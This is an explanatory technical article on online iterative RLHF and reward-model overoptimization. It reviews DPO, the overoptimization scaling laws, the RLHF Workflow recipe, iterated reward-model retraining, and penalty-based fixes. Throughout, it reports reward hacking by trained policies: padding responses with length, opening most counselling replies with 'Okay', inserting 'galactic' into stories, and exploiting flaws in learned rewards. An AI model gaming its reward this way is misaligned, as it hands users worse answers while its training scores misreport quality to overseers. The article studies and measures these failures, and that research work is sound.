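# Online iterative RLHF as a reply to reward-model distribution shift

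## What problem is online iterative RLHF meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher under the second model. In the ordinary, offline version, all the comparisons are collected before this further training begins. The second model's scores then become unreliable as the language model's responses grow less like the ones people compared. Online iterative RLHF is meant to fix this by gathering new comparisons in rounds, each time on responses from a recent version of the language model.

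### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had some fine-tuning on examples of good responses, called the reference policy and written $\pi_0$. In this field, a "policy" is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers then collect preference pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer.

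A reward model turns such choices into scores. The usual assumption behind it is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response $a$ to a prompt $x$ has some true reward $r^*(x,a)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a_1) - r^*(x,a_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

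A score gap of zero means people are equally likely to choose either response, and a gap of 1 means they choose the higher-scoring one about 73 percent of the time. Developers fit the reward model by finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding ten to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

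$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,a)] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the policy's own responses, measured in nats. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), this penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the policy's responses.

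The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(a|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(a|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,a)/\eta\big)$$

Each response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ exactly takes far too much computation because it is a sum over every possible response, so the traditional approach approximates the solution with reinforcement learning.

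Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets around this with some algebra. Solving the equation above for the reward gives $r = \eta \log(\pi/\pi_0) + \eta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt go into the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a prediction of human choices in terms of the policy alone, and DPO trains the policy to make the recorded choices probable by minimizing

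$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\eta \log\frac{\pi(a_w|x)}{\pi_0(a_w|x)} - \eta \log\frac{\pi(a_l|x)}{\pi_0(a_l|x)}\right)$$

over pairs with a preferred response $a_w$ and a rejected response $a_l$. There is no separate reward model to train. There is still a reward, though, implicit in the policy's own probabilities, and it rests on the same finite set of comparisons.

### What goes wrong away from the data

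In a simple example, a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy nearly always gives A, which is good, and very occasionally gives B, which is worthless. The reward model scores A correctly but badly overrates B. With $\eta = 0.2$, the exact solution gives the following.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
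| A | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | about 0.40 |
| B | 0.01 | 0 | 2 | about 0.60 |

The bonus for A is $e^{5}$, or about 148, and the bonus for B is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is enough to outweigh B's roughly hundredfold lower starting probability. Expected learned reward, the only measure available during training, rises from 1.01 to 1.60, so the run looks successful, but expected true reward falls from 0.99 to about 0.40.

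The KL penalty does not prevent this, because the policy's move of about 2.1 nats incurs a penalty of 0.42 but gains 0.59 in spurious reward. A heavier penalty helps, and at $\eta = 1$, B rises only to 2.7 percent. But it would hold the policy back just as much if B really were the better response.

The reward model could easily be this wrong about B because few of its training comparisons include B. If developers draw 100 pairs of responses from the reference policy, only about two will compare A with B. Overestimating a rare response does more damage than underestimating it, because optimization amplifies overestimates. If the reward model had underrated B, a response with 1 percent probability would have become even rarer, and almost nobody would have noticed.

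Distribution shift is the gap between the responses a reward model was trained on and those the current policy produces. Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the learned reward while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring overoptimization with human labels is expensive because tracking true quality through a training run takes so many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) avoided this expense by replacing the human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

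The gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The left-hand formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score, and the right-hand formula is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ the eventual decline. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). Larger reward models and more data both gave better gold scores.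 A KL penalty acted only like early stopping, since the gold score at any given distance from the reference policy was the same with or without it. The researchers suspected that this depends on training settings.

Gao and colleagues expected distribution shift to be the main cause of the decline. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy then produces answers well past the point where length helps. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but they did not isolate the cause by experiment. Whether they are right matters here because fresh data is a remedy for distribution shift in particular.

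The effect also occurs without a simulated judge. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the two. The reward models agreed about the policy until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one being optimized gave it higher scores than the other. The effect also occurs in DPO, which does not use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula above also fits the results of DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

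In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measure the shift by the average ratio of new to old probability, $\pi/\pi_0$, and put it above $\exp(25)$, or about 70 billion. They infer this from a plot of the square root of the KL divergence in the Anthropic paper. The inference is fair, because a divergence of 25 nats implies an average ratio of at least $\exp(25)$. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the ratio compounds over every token (word or piece of a word) in a response. A 250-token response reaches $\exp(25)$ if each token becomes about 10 percent more probable on average. A reward model can also judge a response it has never seen if it has seen similar ones. Still, a dataset from the reference policy will contain hardly any of the responses that the trained policy typically gives.

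### Why not just collect more data at the start?

Collecting more comparisons from a fixed policy improves true reward only slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, all on responses from a fixed reference policy. The best achievable gain in true reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 doubles $\log M$ but increases the best achievable gain by only about 40 percent. Their theory assumes that developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards, and the researchers leave adaptive collection to future work.

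Even unlimited data from the reference policy may not produce a reward model that suits a later policy. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that a reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best compromise for the responses in the data. A different compromise would be best for the later policy's responses. One way to find it is to collect human comparisons on those responses, but they judged this too slow and costly. They instead gave more weight to the old comparisons whose responses the later policy would be likely to produce. This needs no new labels, but their guarantee weakens as the largest weight grows, and the weights grow as the later policy moves further from the reference policy.

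### The reply: keep collecting

Online iterative RLHF takes the expensive route. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out formally and proved guarantees for it under assumptions about the reward. Their complaint about offline methods is that convergence to the best policy requires data covering the whole space of prompts and responses, which is hopeless when the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. The loop concentrates on the part that the policy actually visits:

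1. Train the policy on all the comparisons collected so far.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the new policy.
3. Obtain a label for each pair.
4. Add the pairs to the data and return to step 1.

In the two-response example, the first round of training makes B common, which exposes the mistake. Of 100 pairs drawn from the new policy, about 48 compare A with B, up from two. People will choose A in about 35 of them. A reward model refitted with these labels should score A roughly one point above B, which is the correct gap, and the next round of training from the reference policy then reduces B's probability to below 0.01 percent. The policy had to get worse before anyone could find the error, which is tolerable during training but less so in a deployed product.

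The idea predates the use of RLHF in chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots using human comparisons of short video clips. They found that collecting new comparisons as the agents learned stopped them from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score.

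For language models, the Anthropic paper is the main precedent. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current models, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on a roughly weekly cycle. They worried that RLHF makes responses less varied, which would narrow the new data, so they deployed several versions at once. They also ran a controlled test on helpfulness. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from early models, and another on the same number drawn equally from early models, models that picked the best of several samples, and the online models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data, and its advantage did not come from having more data. Online training did not fully solve the problem, since human ratings of the online policies still did not match the reward models' predictions.

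Meta did much the same for its chat model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators supplied over a million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive RLHF versions. Before each new round, it collected preferences on the latest model's responses, reasoning that reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them.

### Fresh samples and fresh judgement

The name "online iterative RLHF" covers two practices. Fresh sampling means drawing new responses from the current policy and labelling them with an unchanged reward model. Reward-model retraining means collecting new preference labels on those responses and fitting the reward model again. Anthropic and Meta paid people to judge new responses from the current policy and retrained the reward model on those judgments. The open recipe of Dong and colleagues uses fresh sampling, because open-source groups can rarely afford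 a steady supply of human labels.

Fresh sampling can still improve a policy. A policy trained with DPO on a fixed dataset may misjudge a type of response simply because it rarely appears in that dataset, even when a reward model trained on broader data scores it correctly. Sampling such responses, scoring them with that reward model, and training on the scores then corrects the policy. Dong and colleagues conjecture that this works because reward models usually generalize better than policies do.

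Iterating with an unchanged reward model does not correct that model's errors. In the example, the reward model overrates B and marks it as the better response about 73 percent of the time, whereas people would choose A about 73 percent of the time. More rounds repeat this mistake, and the policy still settles at producing B 60 percent of the time. Xiong and colleagues always measure the KL penalty from the original reference policy, but they describe a contemporary variant that measures it from the previous round's policy. In the example, that change would raise B's share from 60 percent to more than 99 percent in a single further round.

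## What does the RLHF Workflow recipe do, and how much does it gain over offline training?

Dong and colleagues wrote their recipe for groups without the annotation budgets of Anthropic or Meta. It starts from LLaMA-3-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and uses only public data. Three rounds of training raised the model's score on AlpacaEval-2, a chat benchmark, from about 10 percent to 31 percent, while an offline version reached 22.5 percent. The gain is large for a cheap method, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from fresh data, because the offline version differed in several other ways.

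### A reward model trained once

Dong and colleagues train the reward model once, before the loop begins, and collect no new human labels for training. They conjecture that reward models generalize better than policies. As support, they cite an earlier open project in which iterative training with a judge of only 0.4 billion parameters reached 26.4 percent on AlpacaEval-2, a result that is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't test it.

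RLHF Workflow builds its reward model from Meta's chat version of LLaMA-3-8B, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single score. It then trains the model for one pass over ten public preference datasets, which together hold about 849,000 pairs. People labeled roughly a third of the pairs, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labeled the rest.

RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The recipe's reward model was right on more than 99 percent of ordinary chat pairs and about 65 percent of harder ones. Random guessing would be right on 50 percent.

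The team also trained a model that reads two responses side by side, and it did better on reasoning than the simpler model, which scores each response separately. They kept the simpler model for the loop, partly because it can rank many responses with one evaluation each, and partly so they could subtract a length penalty from its scores.

### One round of the loop

The policy starts as LLaMA-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses, and this model stays the reference policy $\pi_0$ throughout. Each of the three rounds then goes as follows:

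1. Sample several responses to each of 20,000 new prompts from the current policy.
2. Score them all with the reward model. Keep the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and drop the pair if the two are identical.
3. Add the new pairs to those from earlier rounds.
4. Run DPO for two passes over all the pairs, with $\eta = 0.1$. Start from the last round's policy, but keep $\pi_0$ as the reference.

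Starting from the last round's policy, rather than going back to $\pi_0$ each time, halved the training time with no visible loss in performance.

The number of samples per prompt is unclear. Dong and colleagues describe picking the best and worst of 8 responses, but the published version also gives 16 responses per prompt. They sampled at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.7 (a higher temperature gives more varied text), so the 16 may be 8 at each temperature, though the appendix does not confirm this. The example commands in their public code, RLHFlow's *Online RLHF* (2024), use 4.

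Taking the best and worst responses is a practical substitute for the theoretical version of the algorithm, which pairs a policy that exploits the existing data with one that explores where the reward is most uncertain. Nobody has a usable formula for that uncertainty in a large neural network, so Dong and colleagues look for pairs that differ a lot while staying close to the current policy. Best-of-$n$ sampling moves at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats from the policy it samples from, or about 1.2 nats for $n = 8$.

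This selection helps when the reward model is right, but it amplifies the model's errors when it is wrong. In the earlier example with the overrated response B, two random samples from the reference policy include both A and B about 2 percent of the time, and eight samples do so about 8 percent of the time. In those cases, the reward model scores B highest and A lowest. Nearly all the other prompts pair A with A, and the recipe drops those pairs. Every remaining pair therefore favors B, whereas labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities would favor it only 73 percent of the time. The DPO loss then keeps falling as B becomes more probable relative to A, and only the limited number of training steps restrains that increase.

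### The gains

Dong and colleagues report three chat benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4 models. AlpacaEval-2 measures how often the judge prefers the model's response to one from GPT-4 across 805 prompts, here with a statistical correction for length. MT-Bench rates two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard gives a win rate on 500 difficult prompts from real users.

| Model | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
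|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |

Iterative training scores higher than offline DPO on all three benchmarks. It also beats Meta's chat version of the same model, which scores 22.9, 8.16 and 20.6. But offline DPO alone accounts for more than half of the total improvement on every benchmark, and about 70 percent on Arena-Hard.

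The AlpacaEval-2 score depends on how the judge is set up. An earlier version of the paper used a different judge setting and gives 37.2 for the iterative model. RLHFlow later listed 30.9 for the released model, which supports the lower number.

The iterative and offline models score within 1.4 points of each other on six academic tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and truthfulness. The largest gap, on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, may be a mistake. The main results give the iterative model 60.4, but the ablation results and RLHFlow's figure for the released model are both 62.2. In the ablation, 60.4 is the score of a different model, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. A score of 62.2 would put the iterative model slightly above offline DPO, which scored 61.8, rather than below it.

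The gains are mostly in how judges rate the model's conversation. RLHF Workflow credits online training with adjusting the style of responses, and names better structure and formatting as key factors in the higher win rate. Asked what gremolata is, the offline model writes one decent paragraph, while the online model writes an introduction, a numbered list of ingredients, some optional extras and a recipe with proportions. Some people will find the second answer more helpful, but AlpacaEval-2's length correction doesn't adjust for any preference a judge has for lists.

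### Does the comparison isolate fresh data?

According to the appendix, the offline baseline made one pass over Nectar, a public preference dataset. The iterative model made two passes over its data in each round, and its prompts came from six other sources. It generated its own responses, the team's reward model labeled them, and each training pair consisted of the best and worst responses in a batch. Any of these differences could have contributed to the 8.8-point gap on AlpacaEval-2.

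A fairer baseline would sample responses to all 60,000 prompts from the starting model, label them with the same reward model, select pairs in the same way, and train once. The recipe's first round is close to this but uses a third of the prompts, so any gains from later rounds are better evidence for iteration. For a second version of the model, RLHFlow reports academic benchmark scores after each round. TruthfulQA rose from 59.6 after the first round to 64.7 after the third, and HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 63.4 to 68.3. The grade-school mathematics score stayed at about 85. These results are encouraging, but each round also adds more data, so the gains may not come only from the data being fresher.

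Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a reason to take the choice of pairs seriously. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred responses in the data and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, they show that the policy minimizing the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a|x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(a|x)}{\pi_l(a|x)}\right)^{1/\eta} \pi_0(a|x)$$

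When $\eta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, this reduces to $\pi_w$, so DPO only learns to imitate the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of those responses largely limits what DPO can achieve.

Their experiments support this. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same prompts, using responses that a 27-billion-parameter reward model had sorted into five quality tiers. Raising the preferred responses from low to best, while keeping the rejected ones at the worst tier, increased the AlpacaEval-2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the tier of the rejected responses moved the score by only about three points when the preferred ones stayed at the best tier.

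That first effect is 10.7 points without any fresh sampling, which is larger than the gap between offline and iterative training in the RLHF Workflow results. Better preferred responses could help explain that gap, since picking the best of 8 is a way to get them and the Nectar baseline had no such step. But the models and datasets differ, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

Pan and colleagues also tested fresh data more directly, by mixing in pairs whose rejected responses came from the model itself. This helped mainly when the preferred responses were good. In that case, replacing 10 percent of the data raised the AlpacaEval-2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and replacing 20 percent gave about the same. With poor preferred responses, the gain was only about two points. They kept the share small because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data can make training unstable. The RLHF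 Workflow recipe uses only on-policy data, so it is somewhat surprising that its results over three rounds show no sign of this instability.

### Swapping the labeller

The most informative experiment in RLHF Workflow changes the reward model but keeps the same training loop. Dong and colleagues reran their recipe with UltraRM-13B, an existing open reward model, and separately with their own reward model plus a penalty of 0.001 points per character of response.

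| Reward model in the loop | AlpacaEval-2 | Arena-Hard | Average length on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 |
| Their own, with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 |

With UltraRM-13B as the reward model, three rounds of fresh sampling scored lower on AlpacaEval-2 than one pass of offline DPO, which scored 22.5. The responses were as fresh as those in the run with the team's own reward model, but UltraRM-13B is a worse reward model. Its scores correlate more strongly with response length (0.19 on average, against 0.06 for the team's model), and it is weak on reasoning. Dong and colleagues suggest, for example, that it may reward code stuffed with comments that people find useless.

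The UltraRM-13B run also reached a lower training loss, perhaps because a bias toward length is simple and consistent, and so easy to learn. Choosing a model by loss alone would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes more generally that DPO has no theoretical guarantee on how much a lower loss raises expected reward.

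The length penalty cut responses by about 42 percent and raised the AlpacaEval-2 score by almost seven points (the earlier version of the paper reports a higher score, 41.9, for this model too). But the Arena-Hard score fell to 22.1, slightly below offline DPO. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard, which had no length correction in their tests, rewards long answers. If they are right, some of the iterative model's advantage on that benchmark comes from padding. They also say that iteration amplifies length bias, as one would expect when the same slightly biased judge labels every round. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran into similar trouble and built a length penalty into the training itself in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*.

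A later experiment suggests that the choice of labeller also matters. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), online DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse with labels from a small model trained on offline preference data than with labels from a dedicated reward model. Both labellers had about half a billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference. The suggested explanation is that the policy's new responses differed from the offline data and the small model could not reliably tell them apart, which would be the original distribution-shift problem occurring in the labeller.

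Online DPO avoids distribution shift in the pairs it trains on, but not in an unchanged reward model that scores them. Explanations of the method often omit this distinction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, lists "no distribution shift" among its advantages. Some tasks can avoid the problem by using rule-based rewards instead of a learned reward model. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), a group that includes two of the recipe's authors, later ran iterative DPO this way on mathematics problems. Most chat prompts, however, have no rule for scoring responses.

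### Same preferences, different sampling

Dong and colleagues cite earlier evidence for online training from *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo and colleagues, 2024), where online versions of several offline methods did better than the originals in extensive experiments. The cleanest test came from Google DeepMind in the same month as the RLHF Workflow paper. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave an offline and an online method the same preference dataset. The offline method trained the policy directly on the dataset, while the online method used it to train a preference model (a judge that compares two responses), which then labelled fresh samples from the policy. Both methods used the same loss, a close relative of DPO.

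It isn't obvious that the online method should outperform offline training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, going online provides new information about the true reward. Here, the online policy's only feedback comes from a reward model trained on the same preference pairs as the offline policy.

Tang and colleagues compared policies trained online and offline at equal KL divergence from the starting model, using a separate gold preference model to judge quality. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached higher peak quality on all four tasks (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat), with the clearest advantage in summarization and helpfulness. The setup favored offline training, because they pooled its results over many hyperparameter settings but used one fixed setting for the online runs. However, they did not match the two methods on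 compute, and online training needs more.

This is better evidence for fresh sampling than anything in the RLHF Workflow paper, but why fresh sampling works is less clear. Tang and colleagues tested whether online data covers a wider range of responses and whether offline data suffers from low-quality ones, and neither idea convincingly explained the gap. Larger policies did not close it. Offline policies were better than online ones at telling good responses from bad, yet they wrote worse responses. Offline training did improve when its dataset was generated from something close to the starting policy, which amounts to doing the first round of an online method. Offline algorithms may still have room to improve, since *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that fixing DPO's known flaws could change the comparison in some settings.

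Tang and colleagues also measured what happens when training goes on too long, which Dong and colleagues did not. The RLHF Workflow paper has no gold reward model and no curve of true quality against KL divergence, so readers cannot tell from its scores whether the three rounds ended before or after true quality peaked. The closest thing to a warning is a remark that another version of the model scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval-2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard but lost a good deal of academic ability. Dong and colleagues suspected that such scores partly reflect overfitting to the benchmarks, and they made the final choice of which model to present by having people evaluate responses to some random prompts.

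In the DeepMind experiments, online policies peaked higher than offline ones, but their win rates under the gold judge also fell as they moved further from the starting model. The online policies trained only on fresh responses, but the preference model labelling those responses stayed the same throughout.

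## Does retraining the reward model on fresh samples stop overoptimization?

Retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses makes overoptimization milder and delays it, but has not eliminated it in the experiments that measured it. The online policies in the DeepMind study declined under a fixed preference model, so the obvious next test is to collect new labels and refit that model every round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* to learn whether repeated retraining solves the problem, postpones it, or starts a cycle in which the policy exploits a new flaw each time.

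### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues used the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues on a small scale. The policy was Pythia-410M, an open model. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF, and the gold model compared them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

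They ran four rounds, used eight random seeds for most set-ups, and scored the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions. The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the policy's reward by just 0.02 points. The penalty therefore barely constrained the policy, which makes this a harsh test.

The best design pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the reference policy each time. The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the reference policy, and it ended below zero. In later rounds, it stayed positive at the same distance. This distance is extreme because responses had at most 256 tokens, so the typical token had become more than twice as probable as under the reference policy. The gains flattened after about three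 rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design tested.

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most to optimization. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. With pooled data, the two distributions differed little while the policy's responses resembled those in the reward model's training data, but the gap grew again as the policy moved beyond that data. This happened in every round, and the gap grew fastest in the first. Distribution shift would produce this pattern, so the result supports the explanation that Gao and colleagues suspected but did not test. It also suggests that retraining enlarges the region where the reward model is accurate but does not keep the policy inside it.

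However, the measure compares two sets of scores without checking whether the same responses received the high ones, so two reward models could match perfectly on it and still disagree about which responses are good.

### Fresher data or more data?

By the fourth round, the pooled dataset held 4,000 comparisons, against 1,000 in the first, so some of the improvement may come from having more data rather than fresher data. Two other set-ups kept the total at 1,000, one by using only the newest comparisons and the other by drawing equally from every round so far. Both did much better than the first round and avoided its collapse at high KL divergence, so fresh comparisons help even when the amount of data stays the same. The newest-only result comes from four seeds rather than eight.

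Pooling everything worked better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the larger dataset, but they did not test 4,000 comparisons drawn entirely from the starting policy, which would show how much fresh samples add beyond dataset size. As a rough guide, the formula from Aouad and colleagues implies that going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons on a fixed policy's responses raises the best achievable gain by only about 10 percent.

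Combining the reward models instead of the data would carry information between rounds with less compute. Averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models so far did about as well as using the latest one alone. With the 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling the data.

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) gave every method the same number of gold comparisons, between 2,600 and 5,600 depending on the task. For offline methods, all of these compared responses from the initial data. Online methods used 1,600 comparisons from that data, and the rest compared responses from the current policy. On four artificial tasks, such as fitting as many common words as possible into a short text, the online methods reached much higher gold reward. They also beat a fixed reward model trained on 50,000 comparisons,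 none of which used the current policy's responses.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked how often the reward model agreed with the gold reward on the policy's latest responses. The fixed model's accuracy fell during training on most tasks, and at some points it was no better than chance. The retrained model's accuracy held steady and sometimes improved. This is the most direct evidence that fresh labels repair the reward model itself, but it comes mostly from very small models and tasks with simple scoring rules. In a chat experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy, retraining improved accuracy by less and did not consistently raise AlpacaEval scores.

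Ackermann and colleagues sought the same benefit by reweighting old comparisons. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time, according to an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With two rounds of reweighting, the figure was 73.6 percent. That is a large gain for no new labels, but reweighting may not deserve most of the credit, because the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. They tested that change alone with one seed:

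| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Moving reference and two rounds of reweighting | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The reweighting was also very slight, because the researchers limited the variation in the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a billion into about 1.02. The remaining four points are encouraging but not established, since they come from a single seed and results on this task varied by two or three points between seeds. Extra rounds again brought diminishing returns, with a win rate of 74.4 percent after four successive reward models and 74.9 percent after five. The study did not compare reweighting with buying new labels, so we can't tell from it how much new labels would have added.

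### Where should each round start?

A new reward model can correct the old one's mistakes, but a policy that has already learned to exploit those mistakes may not unlearn them. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each round: the reference policy, the latest policy, and a blend of the latest policy's parameters and the parameters it started from.

Restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable approach. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. With the same data handling but a restart from the reference policy, performance improved every round. Blending also gave steady improvement on average, more so with the larger reward model, but seeds that had overoptimized badly still did not recover.

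Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. Long optimization makes a policy give nearly the same response every time, and reinforcement learning needs differences between responses to determine what to reinforce. The new comparisons probably become less informative too. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a good response A and a worthless response B, the policy now gives B 99.5 percent of the time. Of 1,000 fresh pairs, only about 10 would compare A with B, and almost all the others would compare B with B. Even if the gold model labeled every pair correctly, the labels would contain very little information about what a good response looks like.

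Restarting avoids this because the policy regains its original variety and is optimized against a reward model already trained on the last policy's mistakes. However, each round discards the previous round's optimization, including the good parts.

Continuing from the latest policy can work. Ackermann and colleagues started each round from the latest policy and moved the KL reference along with it, and their results kept improving. Their penalty coefficient was 0.05, which is 500 times larger than in the runs where this approach failed, though the reward scales differ. Their policies also stayed within roughly 80 nats of the starting policy, so they probably had not yet collapsed when the reward model was replaced. If so, stopping each round early matters more than which policy the next round starts from.

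The RLHF Workflow recipe also starts each round from the last model, but Dong and colleagues keep the original model as the reference and train on the pairs from all rounds. The set-up that failed for Wolf and colleagues penalized movement only from the latest policy and kept its dataset at a constant size. The recipe also uses DPO, whose best solution depends on the data and the reference policy but not on where training starts, although two passes over the data may not get close to that solution. The failure therefore does not show that the recipe's warm start is harmful. Restarting would also do less for the recipe, because its reward model never changes.

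### Retraining against known exploits

The gold-model experiments use small policies and a simulated judge. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories. The counselling reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences and the writing one from readers' preferences. The study measured quality with two outside benchmarks. MindEval rates counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

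With the reward model alone, the learned reward kept rising over 200 training steps while both benchmark scores peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60 percent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Dynalize, a proposed remedy, changes the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and can add one penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to score highly. A second language model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the response's reward by 0.5 points.

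| Reward | MindEval, peak | MindEval, final | Creative writing, peak | Creative writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peaks and cut the later declines by about 60 percent. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have biased the comparison. The same pattern appeared with two other judges on the counselling conversations, so bias probably does not explain the result.

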